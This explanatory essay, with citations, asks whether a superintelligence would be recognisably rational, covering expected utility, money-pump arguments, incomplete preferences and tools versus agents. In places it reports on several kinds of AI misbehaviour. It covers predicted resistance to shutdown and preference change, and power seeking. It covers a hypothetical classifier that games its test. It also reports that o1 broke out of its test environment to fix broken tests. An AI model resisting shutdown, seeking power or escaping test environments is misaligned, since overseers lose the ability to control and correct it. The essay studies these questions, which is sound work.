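# Would a superintelligent AI be rational in ways humans recognise?

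## What it means to call a machine rational

A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but philosophers, decision theorists and AI researchers argue about whether it would have to be rational, whether people would recognise its rationality, and whether it might follow a logic unlike the human one. The answers matter mostly for prediction. If a highly intelligent mind must reason in a known way, people can predict some of its behaviour before it exists.

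Much of the disagreement comes from the word "rational", which has two everyday meanings. It can mean effective at achieving one's goals, or it can mean resembling a human who reasons well, someone who weighs evidence, gives reasons that others can follow and wants sensible things. In people the two usually go together, so we rarely need to separate them, but a machine could have either quality without the other. For example, one system might run a company better than any executive for reasons that no executive could follow, while another might produce plausible arguments but lose every negotiation.

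### Means, beliefs and ends

Instrumental rationality is choosing effective means to whatever ends one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman who wants a nuclear war above all else, knows that pressing a certain button will start one, and so intends to press it. Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs in ways that track the evidence. Someone who believes in astrology against the available evidence lacks it, even if he plans his week well around his horoscope. Substantive rationality is having ends that there is reason to have. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who arguably lacks it, because he would always choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day.

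Philosophers often use "substantive rationality" in a broader sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023), it means responding to reasons of every kind, including evidence, as opposed to having mental states that fit together. The narrower sense, which concerns only ends, is more useful for discussing machines because epistemic rationality already covers responding to evidence.

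This fitting together is called coherence. An agent's preferences or beliefs are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of decision theory or probability. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see, without knowing anything about his circumstances, that he cannot sensibly keep both. That makes coherence an attractive test for an unfamiliar mind, where an observer may have no idea what the mind has reason to want. But it is a limited test, because a coherent agent can be wrong about nearly everything, and most epistemologists now reject the view that coherence is all there is to rational belief.

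How rational a superintelligence must be depends on how superintelligence is defined. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality: "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He accepts that Parfit's man might be irrational but points out that the man could still be highly intelligent in this sense. On Bostrom's usage, a superintelligence is more or less by definition good at choosing means. If superintelligence is instead defined by performance on tasks, whether it would be good at choosing means is an open question, because a system could outperform people at almost everything without pursuing a single set of ends across its actions. Bostrom also allows that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain.

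### Expected utility

Decision theorists have a precise account of instrumental rationality for agents that do not know what their acts will lead to. The expected utility of an option is the average value of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent chooses option $A$, and $U(o)$ is the numerical value of that outcome. Under the theory, the agent should choose the option with the highest total.

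The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Leaving it at home leads to either a wet walk (utility 0) or a dry walk with free hands (utility 10), so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Taking it means a dry walk carrying the umbrella in any weather (utility 5), so the walker should take it.

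Now suppose a wet walk is worth 2, a dry walk with free hands 8, and a dry walk with the umbrella 4. The three outcomes are still ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it comes to 4, so the advice changes to leaving it. Utilities therefore have to reflect the size of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Most decision theorists today read utilities as measures of preference. The preferences need not be selfish or about pleasure, and a utility function over paperclips is as legitimate as one over friendships.

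Expected utility theory is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, though it has rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on these rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four sources of difficulty for the theory: infinite values, goods that can't easily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. The theory describes people badly, because their choices depart from it in many real situations, but this doesn't settle whether they ought to choose as it recommends.

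### Logic and reasoning

Logic also has a gap between the standard and what people do. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, Ann is either at the museum or at the concert, and she is not at the museum, so she is at the concert. This argument is valid because of its form, so it would still be valid with any other person and places. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion. "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, but its first premise is false.

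The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that it is a confusion to treat the rules of logic as rules for thinking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* sets out his reasons. Logic concerns relations among propositions, whereas reasoning is a process in which a mind changes its beliefs, and doing it well takes more than knowing what follows from what. Suppose a woman believes $p$, believes that if $p$ then $q$, and then notices that all her evidence tells against $q$. Although $q$ follows from her beliefs, she may do better to give up one of them than to accept $q$. Nor should she draw every conclusion she can. From "I am wearing blue socks" it follows that she is wearing blue socks or it is raining, along with infinitely many other trivial conclusions. A mind that spent its time deriving them would be reasoning badly, even if every step were valid.

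Talk of a machine whose logic "differs from human logic" tends to confuse three things: what follows from what, how a reasoner with limited time should manage its beliefs, and how people in fact manage theirs, which often meets neither standard. A machine that avoided the usual human mistakes would reason unlike most people but would meet the standard that human logicians teach. A machine would be much stranger if it accepted that Ann was at either the museum or the concert, but did not treat her absence from the museum as a reason to think she was at the concert. Evidence that machines make different mistakes from people is therefore not by itself evidence that they follow a different logic.

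### Acting as if

An observer may be able to describe a system's behaviour as rational even if nothing inside the system performs a rational calculation. A plant that turns its leaves to the sun behaves as if it wanted light. Economists have long used expected utility this way, as a theory that might predict people's choices correctly without modelling the psychology behind them. Conversely, a program that multiplied probabilities by utilities at every step, as the theory prescribes, would still do badly if its probabilities were wildly wrong.

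Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out that every possible history of behaviour maximises some utility function, because there is always a function that ranks exactly that history above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, accepts the point. Even a robot that lies on the ground twitching maximises a utility function that ranks that exact sequence of twitches highest. The prediction that a machine will maximise expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour unless it also limits what the machine's utilities are about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, requires only that the description be useful and makes no claim about how the system works inside.

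### Three claims about superintelligence

Arguments that a superintelligence would be recognisably rational usually run together three claims:

1. Great capability requires the coherent pursuit of goals.
2. Any capable reasoner must share human logic and human concepts.
3. The model of a rational agent therefore predicts what a superintelligence will do.

A machine could reason in ways people recognise without pursuing goals consistently, or the reverse. It might follow rules of reasoning that logicians accept but have no lasting goals. Or it might pursue one goal relentlessly using concepts that people lack. An observer could then predict that it would succeed without understanding how.

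The claim about goals owes much of its prominence to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, whose paper *The basic AI drives* (2008) argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions and will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. A transcript of his talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), summarises the reasoning. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its fuel. Anyone who can charge it for each leg has a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. Markets and natural selection penalise such flaws only when a competitor is exploiting them. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every flaw that anyone might exploit, and would have a reason to remove each one if the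 repair did not take too many resources. Omohundro describes the limit of this process as a "rational economic agent".

The theorem Omohundro relies on shows only that an agent that avoids such losses behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility. Omohundro also claims that the machine will store an explicit utility function and guard it, but this is a claim about mechanism and does not follow from the theorem. His separate reason for it is that a system whose later versions will also rewrite themselves does well to make its present goals clear to them. That is plausible for a system that already has goals and plans far ahead, but it is much less clear how it applies to a system that does neither.

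Bostrom relies on less theory. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, but that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, serve almost all final goals. People might therefore be able to predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. He adds that such predictions become more useful as intelligence rises, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what its goals require. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also argued for thinking about AI in terms of utility functions over the real world. The researcher Steven Byrnes interprets him as saying that AIs with such utility functions are the most effective kind, and that people will keep making AI more effective until they build them.

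Byrnes was commenting on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (Krueger, 2019), which named the claim about goals and defined it roughly as the claim that unbounded growth in a system's capabilities drives unbounded growth in its rationality. Krueger suspected that it was false. His example is a program that learns to sort inputs into classes. Such a program can rarely reach 100 per cent accuracy through better prediction alone, but it could do so by tampering with the test so that every item belonged to the same class. An agent that cared about accuracy would tamper if it could. Krueger wrote that, in his experience as a machine learning researcher, ordinary learning programs do not, even when they have the opportunity. He concluded that rationality looks more or less like a design choice, since engineers can make a system short-sighted or build a faulty model of the world into it.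 This is one researcher's experience with simple learners, from 2019, and is weak evidence about later systems that act on computers over long stretches. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a system pursues whatever number its developers trained it to raise.

One commenter on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* defended the claim by imagining an agent that is rational in every respect except that its designers have made it certain that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). If the agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build in that certainty, because it expects any intelligent successor to work out for itself whether 51 is prime, so the successor does not inherit the error. As the commenter concedes, this agent was almost perfectly rational to begin with, and a messier mind, such as a human one, might not correct its errors in the same way.

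Other doubters accept part of the claim. AI Impacts finds that systems which already have preferences face some pressure towards coherence, but the strength of that pressure is unknown, and there is no proof that advanced AI must be coherent. Shah, in the comments on Krueger's post, calls the expected utility theorem vacuous in this setting. He still expects advanced AI to pursue goals, because people want things done and goal-directed systems are the one way they know of getting machines to do them. He notes that people could also build useful systems of another kind, such as Google Maps. Krueger was right to want this argument kept separate from his thesis. If capable machines pursue goals because customers ask for such machines, then capability does not require goals, and different customers could get machines of a different kind.

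### Why language models are awkward evidence

Many of the measurements that bear on these claims come from language models. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, most of it by people. The network repeatedly predicts the next piece, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next a little more probable. To do this well, the network has to reproduce how people argue, including how they argue badly. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and further adjustments make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores might reflect the preferences of human judges, for example, or an automatic check that a sum is right. Many models write a chain of thought, the intermediate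 text that comes before the answer, and reinforcement learning can change that text as well.

Training on human writing teaches a model human habits, so when a language model reasons like a person, the likeness may come from that text and have nothing to do with what intelligence requires. Reinforcement learning trains a model to do whatever scores well, and an automatic checker gives a correct proof full marks whether or not a person would have found it that way. A later system that gained most of its ability from such scores could lose much of the resemblance, and one that never learned from human writing might have little to begin with.

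## Whether avoiding losses requires consistent preferences

The main argument that capable machines will pursue goals coherently rests on money pumps like the one in Omohundro's talk. A very capable agent would not fall for them. According to the argument, only agents that act as if they maximise expected utility are safe from every money pump, so a very capable agent will act that way.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

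The mathematics comes from a theorem about preferences between lotteries that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome is simply a lottery in which that outcome has probability 1. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
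- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to having Y for sure, and prefers Y for sure to some other gamble between them. No outcome is so bad that the slightest risk of it outweighs everything else.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both options come with the same chance of getting Z instead.

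An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities come from the agent's attitude to risk. If we give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0, the utility of anything in between is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting it for sure and taking a gamble with chance $p$ of the best outcome and chance $1-p$ of the worst. For example, if staying at home is the worst outcome and a month in Rome the best, someone who would just as soon have a week in Rome as a 0.7 chance of the month gives the week a utility of 0.7. Independence then allows us to replace any outcome inside a larger lottery with its matching gamble, so the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

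The theorem is not about trade or loss, and it does not show that any agent must satisfy the axioms. Showing that requires a reason why violating them would leave an agent worse off, and money pumps are the usual candidate.

### How a money pump works

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a scholar in 1955 who is considering three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B because the title is grander and the pay only slightly lower, and she prefers B to C for the same reason. But she prefers C to A because the extra $1,000 matters more to her than the grander title.

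Suppose she holds A and the dean charges 1 dollar per swap. She pays 1 dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She is back where she started and 3 dollars poorer, and the dean can begin again. (Gustafsson's dean charges 20 dollars a swap, and makes 60 on each round.)

If the scholar knows all three offers in advance, she can protect herself by reasoning backwards. She knows that at the third offer she would pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and less money, and she prefers C to that. The pump fails because she refuses the second offer and keeps C, having paid 1 dollar for something she wanted more than A.

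Gustafsson accepts this and changes the order of the offers. The dean now begins by asking for 1 dollar to go away. If the scholar refuses, he offers a free swap of A for B, and if she refuses that too, a free swap of A for C. She would take C at the last offer, so her real choice at the second offer is between B and C, and she would take B. Her real choice at the first offer is therefore between B and paying 1 dollar to keep A. She pays if she prefers A to B by more than a dollar's worth, even though she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson can extend the sequence until she pays over a million dollars. Foresight alone therefore doesn't protect an agent with circular preferences.

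### From money pumps to advanced AI

In a 2007 paper, a year before *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro set out to derive the whole expected utility theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities like the scholar's, rather than assuming its axioms. Yudkowsky later wrote that "a large family of coherence theorems" all reach the same conclusion, that if an agent is not visibly defeating its own purposes, people can view it as having consistent utilities and probabilities. Both then add the premise that a sufficiently advanced AI will not throw away what it values.

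Writers who accept the argument usually predict that such an AI will appear to pursue goals, gather power and resources, and resist being shut down or having its preferences changed. Those predictions need a further argument about what the AI assigns utility to because, as Shah pointed out, any behaviour fits some utility function. Critics also dispute the earlier claim that an AI that avoids losses must maximise expected utility.

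In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) reviewed the theorems that writers on AI cite and found that none supports this step. He calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not concern dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments show that some agents will accept bets that are sure to lose, but they concern degrees of belief and put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem links avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley thinks Omohundro's derivation also overlooked completeness, so it showed at most that preferences should not be circular.

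One commenter on the post replied with a small theorem of his own. Suppose that for every pair of possible worlds, an agent has a price it would pay to move from one to the other. If no round trip ever costs it money, its preferences cannot be circular. This draws a conclusion about preferences from the absence of money pumps, but as the commenter said, it assumes complete preferences, because the agent has a price for every move. He conceded that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense of the term, though he found that sense odd. He and Thornley agreed on the mathematics, and also that an argument for AI risk needs more than coherence theorems.

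### Preferences with gaps

Thornley distinguishes two ways to have no preference between options. Someone choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills is indifferent, and one extra bill in either pot decides the matter. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg need not decide anything. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness, which requires either a preference or indifference between any two options. Completeness can look too trivial to violate because an agent that faces two options has to do something, but on Thornley's account its choice may reflect a preferential gap instead of a preference or indifference.

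An agent with gaps in its preferences seems vulnerable to a money pump. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg minus 1 dollar. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference between the two, so it might accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent might accept again. It would then have the egg back and have lost a dollar, although neither swap went against its preferences.

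But the agent need not accept. The scholar's preferences lead her to pay, whereas this agent could refuse either swap without acting against any preference. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. When the agent gave up the egg, it turned down A, so it will not accept A-minus. It keeps the album and loses nothing. Its preferences remain incomplete, because it still has no preference between the egg and the album.

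This rule would be a bad rule if it sometimes forced the agent to choose an option it liked less than another available one. Thornley proves that this never happens if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Such an agent gives up A only if it can later get some option B that is no worse than A. When the later choice comes, B is still available and the rule permits it. The agent also won't prefer a forbidden option to B. Every forbidden option is worse than A, so if B were worse than one of them, B would be worse than A too, which it is not. An agent that does not know what offers are coming may still lose money, but through lack of information rather than a fault in its preferences.

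### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson agrees that the simple pump forces nobody to lose, and he built a longer one that does. In terms of the egg and the album, the agent holds the egg, and a trader has four offers. He makes each one only if the agent has refused the one before, and an acceptance ends the trading:

1. Pay 1 dollar and keep the egg.
2. Pay 2 dollars and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
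4. Swap the egg for the album and pay 1 dollar.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the egg for free. Now suppose that a few dollars' difference would not make the agent prefer the egg to the album, or the album to the egg. We can then work backwards from offer 4, which the agent might accept because it has no preference there. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks getting the album less a dollar instead of the album, with no prospect of anything the agent prefers to the album, so a cautious agent accepts offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between the egg less 2 dollars and the album, and the agent might choose either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks losing 2 dollars instead of 1, with no prospect of anything the agent prefers to the egg less a dollar. So the cautious agent accepts offer 1 and pays a dollar for an egg it already owned.

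This reasoning relies on the assumption that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still open. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. Under Thornley's rule, earlier refusals matter too. An agent that follows the rule will not accept offer 4 after refusing offer 3, because it has already turned down the album at a better price. It also will not accept offer 2 after refusing offer 1. It ends up with either the egg or the album and pays nothing in either case.

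Gustafsson thinks it is a mistake to care about past refusals, because once the egg is gone, the chance to have kept it is a sunk cost. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* expresses the opposite intuition about his pump for circular preferences, and asks why an agent that can see the whole sequence of offers should reason as if it had no memory. It is hard to settle whether reason requires people to ignore past refusals, but the answer matters much less for predicting what machines will do. A machine with a memory can follow Thornley's rule whether or not doing so is rational, and traders can't exploit a machine that follows it.

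Gustafsson counts preferences as irrational if there is any possible situation, however unlikely, in which they would force a loss. He was not trying to predict how machines will behave, and he says that his argument against circular preferences is not meant to show that avoiding them is useful. He does remove one practical objection to completeness, that no finite mind could store a ranking of every pair of options. A mind could work out each ranking when it is needed, as a calculator works out sums without storing them all.

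### What an observer would see

Some researchers still think that incomplete preferences lead to losses. In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth described an agent that will not trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but he saw nothing wrong with its behaviour. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, he reversed his view and held that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

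Petersen (2023) replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with proofs about a rule close to Thornley's. Under this rule, the agent lists the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not worse, at an earlier stage, than another plan on the list. Petersen proves that an agent that has preference gaps and follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance events affect what happens. The rule only chooses among plans the agent already finds acceptable, so the agent never has to act against a preference.

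Petersen also asked whether the rule would gradually turn such an agent into one with complete preferences, since every refusal limits what it may do later. This matters to him because Thornley hopes to use gaps in preferences to build machines that do not resist being switched off. Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but before it moved, either destination was acceptable to it. Petersen also proves a result for agents that meet offers they had not foreseen. If the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare options within a class but not across classes, then however many choices it faces, it will always have at least as many options to choose between arbitrarily as there are classes.

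One commenter objected that this only moves the change to the beginning, because the agent somehow picks a plan at the outset and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that favour the plan. This is a serious worry for anyone trying to control the agent, since it may defend the plan it has picked. Petersen and the commenter are both right about predicting the agent. Nobody can infer from its preferences which plan it will pick, but once it has picked one, an observer can treat it much like any other maximiser.

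### Machines that break independence

Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on the agent having complete preferences, so an agent that can keep gaps in its preferences without being exploited also escapes those pumps. An agent might also have complete preferences and break one of the other axioms on purpose. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) proposes training machines with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts whatever good they would do. Since almost every act carries a tiny risk of killing someone, the machines would first calculate how seriously an act is expected to violate a duty and round the result. Small enough risks would round to zero, and the machine would then choose by expected value.

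His example is Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, pulling the trigger kills Amber and not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger only frightens her. If Ronnie knew that chamber 1 was loaded, his duty would forbid him to pull. If he knew that it was another chamber, he would have no reason to pull. But he doesn't know, and if a 1 per cent risk of killing counts as zero, the many lives at stake make pulling the better choice. He should then pull, even though he would refuse if he knew which chamber was loaded. A maximiser of expected utility would never choose this way.

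A trader could exploit Ronnie. If someone is about to tell him which chamber is loaded, he can foresee that he will refuse to pull the trigger whatever he hears, so he would pay a small amount not to find out. Barrington nevertheless argues that such machines would not behave irrationally and that their environment would not push them into becoming maximisers. The second claim is believable if traders rarely get the chance to charge a machine for keeping information from it.

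### Whether the repair is worth the cost

Even if a sound money-pump argument supported every axiom, a capable machine might not obey them all. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose critique is cited in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), argues that the drawbacks of full compliance probably outweigh the losses it prevents. A flaw in an agent's preferences does harm only if someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and is able to. For example, a trader who wants to exploit a machine's circular preferences over a rare mineral needs a supply of the mineral. The trader also has easier methods, such as fraud and trading on better information, which would work even on a perfect maximiser of expected utility.

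Bales gives several reasons why a machine might not make its preferences consistent. For the same effort, improving its understanding of the stock market might protect its money better. Exact maximisation also takes an enormous amount of computation. And sometimes the machine would not want its preferences fixed, although Omohundro expected a machine that can rewrite itself to remove its own flaws. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor whose preferences are consistent and which prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. The original machine prefers C, so from its point of view the successor is paying to make things worse.

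Bales adds an example from business. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, yet by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely and many boards still vote this way, so either the flaw seldom does them much harm or voting has advantages that make up for it. Bales does not treat this as decisive. The flaw might be harmless in a boardroom because a board that found itself paying to get back to X would probably notice and stop, and a capable machine could do the same.

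The argument that Bales attacks is stronger than Yudkowsky's own claim in 2015, which was that sufficiently optimised agents *appear* coherent. On this view, a superintelligence need only have no flaws that people could find. It might break the axioms in ways that only an equally capable mind could detect, and people would still do best to treat it as a maximiser. Bales similarly expects development to push machines towards behaving like an agent that nobody can exploit, especially in situations that are common and carry a serious risk of exploitation.

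People should not expect to make a guaranteed profit by trading with a superintelligence. This prediction is useful but narrow, because a machine with gaps in its preferences and a good memory would also avoid guaranteed losses. Avoiding them would therefore not show that a machine maximises expected utility.

The pressure towards consistency is therefore real, as Grace (2021) holds in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but it is much stronger against some flaws than others. It is strongest against circular preferences over things that people trade often, because anyone who notices the circle can collect again and again. Against gaps it is weak if Thornley and Petersen are right, since a rule about past refusals costs little and prevents the loss. (Bales suspects that the pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to model a machine's behaviour, though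 he does not argue for this at length.)

The money-pump argument for continuity is the weakest. Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump against agents that violate it. For example, an agent that regards some outcome as infinitely bad will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of it, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk. This may be unwise, but each payment slightly reduces the agent's risk, so it never suffers a sure loss.

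Designers also have some freedom over how consistent a system's preferences are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose tool-like systems whose preferences are locally coherent but do not fit together into one utility function. A trader might have to deal with such a system across several tasks to pump money out of it, and the system's owners could decide which traders have that access.

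## Whether consistent preferences amount to pursuing a goal

A superintelligence with perfectly consistent preferences might still not be trying to achieve anything. Common predictions about advanced AI, such as that it will gather resources and resist being switched off, are about highly goal-directed systems, whose behaviour is largely explained by their steering towards particular outcomes.

### A utility function for every behaviour

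Shah argued in 2018 that consistent preferences do not imply goal-directedness, and the twitching robot is a version of his main example. Suppose we know what the robot would do after every possible history of the world. We can turn that description into a utility function:

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot would take action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

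The robot scores 1 at every moment, and no other behaviour would score higher. If the robot can break down, though, it might collect more points by departing from its routine once and surviving longer. We can prevent this by giving it no points after its first departure. The same method works for a program that always picks the option labelled "A".

Shah thought that such a machine could even be intelligent, since part of it might predict the future very accurately without affecting what the machine did. He agreed that nobody would build this, but then the reason to expect goals is what people would choose to build, not a theorem. He also pointed out that in a world without chance, most of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms have nothing to apply to. The only remaining requirement is that choices must not go in circles, and it would be odd if that alone implied that a machine will seek power.

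Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, considered whether limiting what preferences can be about would rescue the argument, and found no limit that works. He imagined a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If preferences are about the state of the world at one moment, the traveller has wasted $150. But if they are about whole histories, the traveller may just have wanted a round trip, and no behaviour counts as inconsistent.

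Limiting preferences to momentary states would also exclude sensible goals. An author might want someone to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and no snapshot of the world could show whether that has happened. In any case, the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, because he is older and remembers the trip. People ignore such differences because they seldom matter to them, but no theorem requires a machine to do so. Ngo concluded that formal coherence predicts real behaviour poorly and that it is better to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement.

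### Grace's reply

Grace replied that pressure towards consistency still affects what machines will do, because it can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She added that a system is consistent only if its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, whatever utility function an observer invents for it. She gives the example of two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

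Her main example is an assistant program that wants its owner to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these differently each time it compares them. It agrees to a membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one at $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. The program has wasted money that it wanted its owner to keep, so it has a reason to change how it weighs things. If it doesn't change, its makers have a reason to fix it, and a rival program without the flaw has an advantage.

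Grace expects the repaired program to keep roughly the preferences it had before. Suppose a creature is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less effort. A company that keeps rotating three chief executives with different plans spends much of its effort undoing its own work, and would achieve more under any one of them. So a system that already has weak preferences about outcomes will tend to pursue them more effectively as it becomes more consistent.

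This argument assumes that the system already has some goals. Shah replied that he did not dispute the step from weak goals to strong ones, but doubted the step from intelligence to weak goals. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system would not care about anything, and he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 cared about anything. Grace also allows that her argument may not apply to a creature that has nothing like preferences, so they disagree much less than it first appears.

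Ngo questioned whether anyone knows what it means for a real system to have the inner preferences Grace describes. He compared utility to the health points of game characters, who die when their points run out. Health points are related to health, but they would not help a doctor design an artificial liver. Similarly, researchers can't yet say what inside a neural network would count as two preferences in conflict. Grace admits she is not sure when an internal feature should count as a preference.

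The pressure towards consistency also has limits. A creature that hasn't settled on a price for red balls could avoid losses by following Thornley's rule about past refusals, so it might never need to settle on one. Grace does not claim that the pressure is always strong, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

### Where the first goals could come from

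A system could get its first goals from training. Yudkowsky replied to Shah that reinforcement learning would remove a preference for exact histories. Developers usually grade outcomes, and a system that goes round in circles gets worse grades, so training would remove a preference for doing so.

This is a good argument, but it differs from the one Shah attacked. It relies on a prediction that developers will train systems on outcomes, and its strength also depends on what they grade. A system that repairs a large program gets credit only if many steps fit together, so it has to keep working towards the result. A system graded on one short answer at a time is under much less pressure to do so.

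*Aren't AIs just tools?* makes a similar case on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence. It argues that engineers cannot get docile tools just by wanting them, because training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is evidence that a model can persist with a task in ways its developers did not plan, but it doesn't show that the model had goals that outlasted the task. Another reason the site gives to expect agents is that AI companies are trying to build them because users want them.

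### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that very capable AI could be a tool rather than an agent. His example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. On his account, a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. The tool then displays the result for a person to use or ignore, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in most software, and Karnofsky expected the same to be true of advanced AI.

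The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people would not stick with tools, because tools are slower. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

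Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can choose to only communicate. The best agent should therefore be at least as good as the best tool, if it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. An agent can also improve its learning by choosing which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think about a problem.

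The commercial argument is strong, but the argument about intelligence is weaker. Even if the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, the best tool could still be superintelligent. Many of Gwern's examples are also choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine most closely. A system can make those choices well without pursuing any goal in the outside world.

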